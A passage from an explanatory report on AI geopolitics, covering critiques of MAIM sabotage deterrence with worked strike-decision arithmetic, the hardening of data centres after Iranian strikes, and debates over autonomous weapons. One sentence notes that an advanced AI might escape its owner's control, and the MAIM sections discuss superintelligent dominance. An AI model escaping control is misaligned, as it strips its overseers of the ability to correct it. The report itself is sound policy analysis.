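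Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips, compute and data centres. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, none of which is visible in satellite photographs. He cites DeepSeek-R1, which cost considerably less than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. It is a good example of spies missing an advance, but a limited one, because DeepSeek was still catching up with the leaders. It is unclear whether a leap to dominance would leave more traces.

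Intelligence agencies also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with staff at several sites. He thinks China has the easier job, since security at Western laboratories is poor and Chinese companies work closely with a state that watches its own people. American agencies get some help because Chinese companies often publish their models openly. The imbalance gives the side that sees less more reason to assume the worst.

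Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could therefore read the same evidence and both conclude that they were stronger, and wars sometimes start because each side expects to win. A government whose systems a rival had secretly compromised might also enter a crisis without knowing how weak it was.

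The threat of sabotage may make all of this harder to see. A country that fears attack has good reason to hide or understate its progress, and Arnold thinks a disinformation campaign would be rational. The spying that MAIM requires is also hard to distinguish from theft, since an agent who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence has probably learned something about how to build it. The laboratory's government may respond to the spying as it would to theft.

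"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would improve visibility. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state could instead threaten harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, but he points out that states have reason to resist such blackmail.

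Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the dangers of poor visibility to the AI race, not to their proposal, MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare attacks on them anyway, because that is their job. They also point to early work on verifying chip locations and on AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but their reply assumes that governments would attack each other's projects even without it. If they wouldn't, a mistaken estimate would mostly lead a government to spend more on its own AI, whereas under MAIM the same mistake could lead it to attack.

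### A worked example of a strike decision

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AI. The following illustration uses invented numbers and is much simpler than their framework.

A state believes there is a chance *p* that its rival is near dominance. A strike would stop the rival with probability *s*. The state would suffer a loss *L* if the rival succeeded, and it expects a loss *C* from striking, which accounts for the risk of war. The state strikes if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*.

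Let *L* be 100, *s* be 50% and *C* be 20. The state then strikes whenever it estimates that *p* is above 40%, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. The table shows what happens when its intelligence is right and when it is wrong. The true *p* is the estimate a well-informed observer would give.

| True *p* | State's estimate of *p* | Estimated benefit of striking | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
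| 10% | 10% | 5 | Waits | Correct |
| 10% | 60% | 30 | Strikes | Needless strike: pays 20 to avoid an expected loss of 5 |
| 60% | 60% | 30 | Strikes | Correct by this rule: pays 20 to avoid an expected loss of 30 |
| 60% | 10% | 5 | Waits | Missed strike: saves 20 but gives up a benefit of 30 |

In the second row, nine out of ten strikes are against a rival that was not close to dominance. Better intelligence would reduce both these needless strikes and failures to strike a rival that is close to dominance. A more cautious policy would prevent some needless strikes, but the state would also fail to stop more of the rivals that are close to dominance.

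The harm from war, *C*, matters at least as much as the intelligence. With these figures, a strike can never be worth more than 50, even if the state is certain about its rival. A leader who puts *C* at 60 because the rival has nuclear weapons would therefore never strike. If the rival knows that, it has no reason to be deterred.

### Reasons to strike early

A state that is unsure about its rival could wait and learn more. Suppose *p*, the chance that the rival is near dominance, is 50%. Striking today brings an expected benefit of 25 and a loss of 20, for a net gain of 5. If the state waits until it knows the truth, and strikes only if the rival is near dominance, it has a 50% chance of making a strike that brings a benefit of 50 and a loss of 20. The expected gain from waiting is 15, three times the gain from striking today.

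That calculation assumes a strike would still work later. If the rival is protecting its data centres and *s* will soon fall to 30%, waiting is worth only 5, the same as striking now. If *s* will fall below 30%, the state does better to strike now on poor evidence. Waiting looks even worse if the rival might finish in the meantime.

Mazarr thinks a rival might well reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it. It could then block further attacks, which would give it a veto over the whole scheme. A government that feared sabotage would therefore have reason to hurry, and a rival that hurries is the one most likely to alarm everyone else. Arnold describes the same pressure building on both sides. Each side expects the other to attack if the other thinks superintelligence is close. Each also expects to lose badly if attacked, so it concludes that it should attack first, and it knows that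 the other is reasoning the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would last long enough for rivals to respond. An agreed ladder of responses would also let a worried state start with a small one. In the example, a covert cyberattack with the same 50% chance of success and an expected cost of 5 would be worth launching at any *p* above 10%. Governments would act on weaker evidence, so attacks prompted by false alarms would probably become more common, but each would do much less damage than a missile strike.

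This is a good answer as long as the mild options work and the victim can recognise them as mild. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They rightly present this as a danger of the race, but such a country also has little to gain from an escalation ladder if it can't use the milder options.

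### Harder targets and heavier weapons

The critics doubt that the mild options would be enough. Abecassis notes that developers monitor a training run closely and can go back to an earlier checkpoint if someone tampers with it. Even Stuxnet, he writes, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips belong to many organisations, and the machines differ from site to site, so engineers could probably spot an attack and cut the power before it spread to most of the chips. This argument doesn't cover tampering that engineers never notice.

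He also mentions two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other. Both still made progress, but more slowly, and even missile strikes did not halt AI development in the games he had seen. He calls this a limited sample, and the outcome of these games depends heavily on what their designers assume about sabotage.

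If sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter a government that believes world dominance is at stake. The other side would then have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Strategists distinguish denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from punishment, which leaves the country that carries out the act worse off even if it succeeds. MAIM begins as denial, but Abecassis expects it to gradually become punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Denial is usually less likely to escalate, because the attacker only needs to damage the project.

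Critics at RAND find the threat of physical attack hard to believe for a different reason. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That figure covers a whole national industry, but an attacker trying to stop one huge training run might need to destroy only the few sites large enough for the most advanced training. The objection is therefore weaker against such a plan than against one to stop all of a country's AI work.

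Better security could also leave rivals with only missile strikes to threaten, which is the danger *Against Racing to AGI* warns about. In the worked example, cutting a cyberattack's chance of success from 50% to 4% would make it pointless at any *p*, while a missile strike would still be worthwhile when *p* is above 40%. A government might then wrongly conclude that its rival was training its most advanced AI in a particular building, and risk nuclear war by firing missiles at it to keep its threat credible.

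The same paper argues that sabotage could hold back AI only for a time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede this, and want MAIM to last only "for some years", until states can move to something easier to verify. A defender of the proposal, in a reply posted under another critical essay, suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralised so that each stayed vulnerable to sabotage by the other.

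Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI, and the United States to conceal, disperse and defend its own, so that nobody could hope to gain from a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient. MAIM's proponents think a rival would see bunkers for AI data centres as preparation for a rush to dominance, whereas Mazarr thinks they would remove the temptation to attack. Both could be right at different times, since a rival may be provoked to attack while a bunker is being built but deterred once it is finished.

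### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, because nuclear peace rested on the ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM, states are expected to attack first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear half of this contrast into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* an upfront cost. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

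(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, a state that is 90% sure of disarming its enemy would strike for a prize worth about 12. At 10%, the prize would have to be worth 910. Submarines kept the peace by lowering π, the chance of disarming the enemy. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a race to human-level AI, because the loser could not hit back and a country gains no safety by waiting. It models the decision to race, not the decision to bomb, but it helps show what is odd about MAIM, which is meant to keep the peace by ensuring that first strikes succeed.

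Advocates of threatened sabotage can point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the superpowers deliberately stayed vulnerable. But the superpowers mainly left their cities exposed, and they took great trouble to hide their missiles. An AI project on the verge of dominance is more like a missile, because an enemy would want to destroy it before anyone could use it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. For example, nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, whereas an advanced AI might escape its owner's control. Their biggest worry is that the victim could deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would have to consider that risk before it disabled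 an American AI project. Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence. Most governments also regard training an AI as legitimate and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, so whoever struck first would probably look like the aggressor.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider these comparisons unhelpful, since MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation and nuclear deterrence survived even though reality often strained its assumptions. They expect attitudes to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument refutes the claim that MAIM fails because it lacks some feature of nuclear deterrence, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is no evidence that MAIM would be peaceful. It doesn't answer Wildeford and Delaney's biggest worry, because a state can be deterred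 from pre-emption as from anything else.

Critics say that the threat is too weak to believe and also that it is likely to start a war. Both can be true if the governments disagree about how strong the threat is. In the worked example, suppose China puts the cost of a strike at 20 but Washington assumes China puts it at 60. Washington carries on, certain that China is bluffing, and China attacks. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, names a threat that is "real but not believed" as a central way for MAIM to fail. He doubts that anyone should expect the threat to be believed by default, since North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. *Against Racing to AGI* likewise warns that MAIM works only if the leaders on every side already believe in it, and that someone always fails to get the message.

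Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. Many officials would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, even if nobody had planned to attack a data centre.

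The advocates' best reply is that MAIM should be compared with the likely alternative, which they take to be an unrestrained race. *Against Racing to AGI* accepts that a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and says it can't determine which risk is greater. It says deterrence deserves further study, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent. Barnett and Scher gave threatened sabotage and an American government race for dominance the same high rating for risk of war, and gave a middling rating to a future in which private companies carry on with little government interference. If they are right, threatening sabotage is no more likely to lead to war than a government race already under way, but adopting it before such a race begins would make war more likely.

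## The view that data centres are ordinary infrastructure to be protected

MAIM's supporters and critics mostly write about an attacker who fears what a rival's AI may become. Other analysts think an enemy would not need that fear to attack a data centre. They class data centres with power stations and refineries, which armed forces have long attacked, and ask how to protect the buildings and who should pay.

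### Why an enemy would attack one anyway

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Ukraine's October 2026 strikes on three Yandex sites to have little effect on the AI race, but he treats them as a warning to every country that builds data centres. A data centre's systems depend on one another, and it can't be moved out of danger the way American B-1 bombers were when they left Britain that month. The Yandex sites held supercomputers built on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace.

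In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write that Iran gained from its strikes in the Gulf by hurting large American companies and the local banks and payment firms that relied on them, and by making the threat of further attacks believable. None of this depended on AI. But Vogt and Kollars expect AI to raise the stakes because it concentrates so much value in a few places. A traditional data centre might need about 20 megawatts, compared with 11 gigawatts for a site planned in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts for one in Montana. Most American and Chinese sites are at home, where only a very aggressive enemy would strike them. But if a few dozen campuses came to support much of the economy, defence planners would have to protect them from saboteurs and missiles.

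An invader might also want to seize the computers rather than destroy them, and thick walls would do little to prevent that. Taiwan is building data centres in the south of the island, far from the ports and the capital in the north that feature in most invasion scenarios. Vogt and Kollars suggest that China could make seizing the data centres intact one of its aims.

The comparison with a refinery has limits. An operator with copies and spare machines in another city can move a bank's records there in hours, which is impossible with a refinery. Many buyers of advanced AI chips also need a foreign government's permission, while the owner of a bombed refinery doesn't usually need it to buy new parts. The comparison fits everyday cloud services best. For these, Jabbour (2026), of the World Economic Forum, wants governments to treat compute as a basic national utility, partly because industry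 now depends heavily on running AI models.

### The UAE redesigns its campus

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries in planning for such attacks. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, it announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

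Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces after the United States and Israel began bombing it in February 2026. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in March, and in an April video Iran's armed forces named the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, as a possible target. The planners had put this valuable commercial target near an air base that hosts US troops and that Iran had also attacked.

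Emirati officials were already rethinking the project, according to six people who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The single campus will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

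Reuters' sources expect the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, to stay where it is and go ahead largely unchanged, with some added protection from air attack. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, gives that price for the whole redesign, but it applies to the first phase. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. That statement is compatible with the sources' account if it refers mainly to the first phase.

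Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by December G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and begun testing them for service. It was preparing to build the next phase. The finished buildings amount to 4% of the planned capacity. Iran's threats therefore seem to have changed the design of the unbuilt part of the campus without stopping work on the part already started.

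Reuters couldn't establish whether the new plan was final or how it would affect the cost and schedule. The best real example of protection therefore lacks evidence on expense and delay, the main issues in the argument over hardening data centres.

### What each protection costs

Dispersal, the UAE's main change, limits how much an enemy can destroy at once but stretches the defences. In an invented example, ten air-defence batteries around a single campus stop 90% of attacks, but when they are split between five sites, each pair stops only half. An attack on the single campus then has a 10% chance of destroying everything, while an attack on one of the five sites has a 50% chance of destroying a fifth of capacity. The average loss is 10% of capacity in both cases, but no single attack can destroy the whole dispersed network.

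The larger saving is in spare capacity. To keep running at full capacity after losing a site, a company with one 5-gigawatt campus needs a second campus of the same size, while a company with five 1-gigawatt sites needs only one more 1-gigawatt site. At the price of the UAE's first phase, the spare capacity would cost $150 billion for the single campus and $30 billion for the dispersed network.

However, every extra site needs its own land, grid connection, guards and engineers. For these reasons, War on the Rocks recounts, South Korea's defence ministry had merged more than a thousand computer systems from scattered military centres into a single centre, where they would be easier to manage. Merging them also carried a risk. In 2016, North Korean hackers broke into the merged centre and stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files.

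AI training is harder to disperse than cloud services because the sites would have to keep exchanging results. If two sites had to exchange all two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model after every ten-second training step, the link between them would have to carry 1,600 gigabits a second. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the link would need to carry only about 3 gigabits a second. The researchers tested DiLoCo on models much smaller than today's largest, and using it might produce a worse model or lengthen the run. But the run could continue at a slower pace if one site stopped working, and would be harder for treaty inspectors to find.

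Burying a data centre protects it best against bombs but is probably the slowest of these measures. Companies in the United States, China and Europe already run data centres in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, but an AI hall is harder to cool. Vogt and Kollars put a rack of AI chips at over 100 kilowatts and a conventional rack at 5 to 15, so engineers have to remove far more heat from each AI rack. The UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains only in parts of the north and northeast. This may be why officials are considering mountain sites for sensitive data and not for the whole project.

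Blast-resistant walls are a less ambitious defence. They can stop debris and the shock of a near miss, but a direct hit from a heavy weapon may still get through. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the UAE directly, but debris from a nearby strike caused the damage in Bahrain. Strong walls are cheapest when they are part of the original design, which gives the later UAE sites an advantage over existing ones.

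Air defence can stop a direct hit, but companies don't own any, and governments have a limited number of interceptors, which they also need for cities, air bases and refineries. An interceptor designed for ballistic missiles can cost millions of dollars, while an attack drone can cost tens of thousands. Guns and jamming are cheaper, although jamming can interfere with civilian navigation. A government that defends a private data centre gives its owner a large subsidy and leaves something else with less protection.

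Spare power and cooling are the least controversial measures, because operators already install backup generators in case of blackouts. The equipment costs money, sits idle most of the time, and becomes harder to provide as sites grow. A full backup for a 5-gigawatt campus would amount to a second set of large power stations, so an operator will probably back up only some services.

Copies abroad cost little by comparison. Ukraine moved government data out of the country in 2022, beyond the reach of most Russian missiles. The Atlantic Council (2026) points out that Ukraine then depended on the network links to that data, which Russia could attack. CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier* notes that some countries forbid companies to store certain data abroad, so a bank that follows the safest practice may break the law. Neither difficulty is a good reason to keep only one copy. In September 2025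 an accidental fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup.

Insurance can compensate a data centre's owner, but it doesn't keep the service running. Ordinary property policies usually exclude acts of war, and Martin notes that insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*, advises operators to check their property, cyber and liability policies together for gaps in coverage. A government can act as a backup insurer, as the United States did for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. It would then carry part of the risk when companies built in dangerous places, and it should probably require protective measures in return.

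Companies can also build somewhere safer. Mehdi Paryavi, founder of the think tank International Data Center Authority, told Euronews (*Data centres are the new front line*, 2026) that the strikes in Ukraine should make Europe reconsider where it puts its AI infrastructure. But developers chose the Gulf for its cheap energy, plentiful money and location, and Fortune judged that Iran's strikes had not removed those advantages (*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). For many developers, a safer site would mean more expensive electricity or a longer wait for it.

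### Penalties for attackers

No company can afford to defend every building against a state, so some analysts want governments to deter attacks by threatening to punish the attackers. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes that the United States treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on itself. It would not say which companies it meant, and it would meet the first attack with "decisive force". Harding also wants intelligence agencies to share warnings with the companies much sooner, and the government to consider acting as a backup insurer.

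A threat to treat strikes on American data centres as an attack on the United States would have done little to deter Iran, because American aircraft were already bombing the country when it hit Amazon's data centres. The threat might do more to deter a country that is not yet at war with the United States, but American leaders would then have to be willing to fight over a damaged building in, say, Malaysia. If they weren't, the first attack would show that the threat was empty.

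Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious proposal in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed specialists from government, industry and civil society, then asked 14 people at a workshop to score possible measures. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for how hard a measure is to carry out and how much others are already doing. The group was small, and its ranking reflects judgement rather than a test of whether such a strategy would work.

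The strategy would have a detailed, mostly secret part to guide officials and a short, deliberately less specific public part to warn adversaries. Penalties could include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Harding would leave it unclear which companies are protected, whereas Gekker and colleagues would leave unclear exactly how the government would respond. They stress that penalties should be proportionate, and that the government needs a plan for cases where it knows who was responsible but can't prove it in public. Such a plan matters more for stolen models and tampering than for missiles, whose origin is usually obvious.

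They say no US office is yet in charge of producing such a strategy. Defense.info describes a wider version of this problem, in which American defence, diplomatic and development policies on computing sites sometimes undercut one another.

Gekker and colleagues' proposal also conflicts directly with MAIM. They would punish rivals for trying to disable a dangerous AI project, while MAIM requires the United States to accept that rivals can do so. A government could reconcile the two only by promising to protect ordinary AI but not bids for dominance. It would be strange for Washington to do this, since it would be announcing which of its own projects others may sabotage.

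### Saboteurs without a state

Threatened sanctions do little to deter a lone extremist. In April 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. According to the US Department of Justice, he believed he could knock out about 70% of the internet. That estimate was far too high, because large cloud companies spread their services over many buildings. His supplier was an undercover agent who gave him inert devices. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year sentence.

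Attackers have had more success against electricity substations. In 2013 gunmen did more than $15 million of damage to one near San Jose, California, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. In December 2022 an attack in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. Two months later the FBI arrested two people over a neo-Nazi plot to attack substations around Baltimore, and both went to prison. These cases mainly show that a few people can cause a local outage, since the attackers weren't targeting AI and data centres have backup generators.

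In 2025 and 2026 the violence connected with AI was aimed mostly at people. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a reported threat to its staff. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a man from Texas, and by June they were looking for a woman who might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July, while he awaited a preliminary hearing, new details of his mental health emerged in court (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The same spring, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data centre (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*).

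These are serious crimes, but none of them took a data centre out of service. *Physical security outside of the data center inside the white space*, in the trade magazine Mission Critical, counts only five reported cases of physical sabotage or equipment theft at data centres from 2006 to 2016, whereas Iran damaged three data centres in one morning. The count leaves out anything companies kept quiet and ends before AI became a political issue, so it can't show that the danger is still as low. Vogt and Kollars expect terrorist groups to see data centres as symbols of the West, but that remains a forecast. Even in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, Broadband Breakfast's *Dateline Ashburn* found that the immediate risks had so far been much less dramatic than the talk of war.

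Guards, locks, police work and protection for threatened staff can stop most attackers without state backing, and they cost far less than interceptors. An employee with a grudge is harder to stop. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments help vet and monitor people with access to sensitive AI systems, which their experts ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness. This would intrude on employees' privacy and could slow hiring, especially from abroad.

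### Whether protection makes things worse

The main objection to protecting data centres is that an attacker will use a heavier weapon instead. Whether that happens depends on the attacker. A person stopped by a fence won't obtain a ballistic missile, and an army at war has other uses for its best missiles. If Iran had to use three such missiles to damage a building with stronger walls, instead of one drone, it would have fewer left to fire at air bases and cities, and might leave the building alone. A larger warhead would also put people nearby in more danger, so the case for strong walls is better at a remote site than in a city.

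The objection is much stronger when the likely attacker is a rival that fears superintelligence. Such a state might think the target was worth using almost any weapon against, and MAIM's supporters warn that it could attack before a bunker was finished. Chinese planners could see a 5-gigawatt network of American chips, partly underground and defended by interceptors, as part of an American bid for dominance, even if the Emiratis only wanted to keep their banks and ministries running.

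Some protections carry less of this risk than others. Foreign backups of hospital and bank records make an attack less damaging without helping anyone train a more powerful model. Spare AI capacity and buried training halls also help their owner withstand an attack, but the owner can use them to race for more powerful models. A country could therefore begin with backups and everyday services, and keep these in separate buildings from its largest training runs. The law of war may require this separation in some cases anyway. The country would lose the savings from sharing a building, and rivals would still need a way to check what each building contained.

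Gekker and colleagues raise a related worry that a government that publicly promises to protect its AI sites as strategic assets tells its enemies that the sites are valuable and perhaps vulnerable. This is a reason to word such promises carefully, but it matters less for sites that an enemy has already identified. Iran, for example, published its map of the Abu Dhabi campus five months before Reuters reported the plans to defend it.

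## Opposed views of autonomous weapons

Almost nobody proposes to ban the automatic guns that can protect a data centre from drones, but people disagree about weapons that search for targets, especially people. The Red Cross wants governments to ban weapons that select people as targets or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups formed in 2012, wants a treaty with similar rules. American defence officials, many military lawyers and Ukrainian drone makers instead think armed forces can control these weapons through testing, training and the existing law of war.

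### Killing without soldiers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, mainly argues that autonomous weapons would remove the limit that the number of trained pilots puts on the size of a drone attack. If an attacker had 10,000 small armed drones, each good for one 20-minute flight, a hundred remote pilots flying without a break would need about 33 hours to use them all, and the victims would have time to take shelter or fight back. If the drones chose their own targets, the same hundred people could launch them as fast as they could unpack them. Russell concludes that a handful of people could kill as many as an army could, and he classes such weapons as weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would leave buildings standing and could select victims by age, sex or appearance.

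Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, applied the same label, weapons of mass destruction, more narrowly in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), to large drone swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous. Drones in a swarm adjust to one another by exchanging messages. In Kallenborn's view, these large armed swarms qualify because they could cause huge harm and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

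Whether autonomous drones count as weapons of mass destruction depends on the definition. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined these as nuclear, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon as destructive as the atomic bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 100,000 people. If one drone in four killed one person, an attacker would need 400,000 drones to kill as many. Ukraine says it built more than two million drones in 2024, so a large country could make enough. Getting 400,000 of them within range of a city at once would be much harder, because small drones don't fly far and people have to transport, charge and release them. An attacker could still carry out a massacre with a few thousand drones, but that would fall well short of the 1948 definition.

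Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, answered Russell in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2017, after Russell helped make the film "Slaughterbots". Scharre argued that nets, guns and jammers can stop small drones, and that governments have little reason to mass-produce weapons for killing civilians. Russell and three colleagues doubted that such defences could protect a whole population. Their doubt is reasonable, because a crowd in a street can't live under netting as soldiers can. But nobody yet knows what share of a very large swarm would get through a city's defences, and the comparison with nuclear weapons depends mostly on that share.

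### Machines reacting to machines

Scharre is more worried about what he calls a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped push the main American share index down by about 9%, though no trader had intended a crash. The index recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can halt fighting between two armies in the same way.

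In a hypothetical example, two navies have armed, uncrewed boats in a disputed strait. One navy programs its boats to fire if a foreign vessel aims a targeting radar at them. The other programs its boats to switch on their targeting radar whenever a foreign vessel comes within two kilometres. Neither rule looks reckless by itself, but together they start a battle whenever boats from the two navies come that close. If nearby boats join in, dozens could sink before either navy's commanders find out.

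Defenders reply that people also start fights by mistake, and that a government has less reason to avenge a machine than a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it would have killed about 150 people and was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The absence of a crew helped keep this crisis small, but a person made the decision and had hours to think about it. Critics add that leaders may start fights more readily when they risk no soldiers, so there could be more incidents even if each was milder.

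To settle the disagreement, someone would need to know how rival autonomous weapons behave when they meet, and whether commanders could stop them in time. A navy can test its autonomous boats only against its guess at the enemy's software, because it doesn't have the software itself.

### Terrorists and dictators

A 2015 open letter, which Russell and thousands of other researchers signed, predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Armed drones need cheap parts rather than the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. The letter argued that once major armies mass-produced autonomous weapons, the weapons would reach the black market, and from there terrorists, warlords and dictators.

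The usual reply is that terrorists don't have to wait for major armies to develop such weapons. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and anyone can download software that recognises people in a video. Critics of autonomous weapons answer that a few home-made weapons are different from thousands of reliable ones. A chemist can still make nerve gas despite the ban on chemical weapons, but the ban did stop companies from selling it by the tonne. A ban on military production of autonomous weapons would therefore help a lot if a violent group had to buy or steal finished weapons, but very little if it could assemble thousands from civilian parts.

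The argument about dictators is different, because a dictator may already have an army but lack soldiers who will fire on their own people. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A ruler with autonomous weapons would need only some loyal technicians. The best reply is that many dictators have found plenty of men willing to shoot, and those who haven't would probably ignore a treaty. Historians could help establish how often soldiers' refusals have stopped a massacre, but the debate mostly relies on single cases such as Moscow.

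### Judgement and responsibility

A weapon that matches sensor readings to a profile doesn't understand what it detects. A soldier might realise that a man with a rifle is guarding his goats, or that a group walking forward wants to surrender. Stop Killer Robots calls the reduction of people to data points "digital dehumanisation". Human Rights Watch, one of its founding members, argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that if an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, there may be nobody to punish, because the programmer may not have intended the deaths, the commander may not have foreseen them, and a court can't punish a weapon.

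Military lawyers answer that the law already holds the commander responsible. Michael Schmitt, who taught at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that a commander who knowingly sends a weapon where it can't tell soldiers from civilians breaks the law, as he would with a wildly inaccurate rocket. US policy follows this reasoning. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rulebook on autonomy, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that someone has to assess the situation and decide to use the weapon lawfully, but the weapon may then operate without a person controlling it or approving each attack.

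According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was vague on purpose because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. The same article gives critics some support, since it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack in its example of the scattered tank formation would be responsible if the swarm broke the law.

Much depends on how well the person who launches a weapon can predict what it will attack. Prediction is fairly easy if the weapon searches a patch of open sea for ten minutes, and close to impossible if it roams a city all day. Some critics think it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, so they would object even to a perfectly predictable weapon, and no test result could change their minds.

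Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive under President Biden, appears less concerned about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. An officer who approves a target from an AI system's list every few seconds technically makes each decision but may exercise little judgement.

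### Jamming and speed

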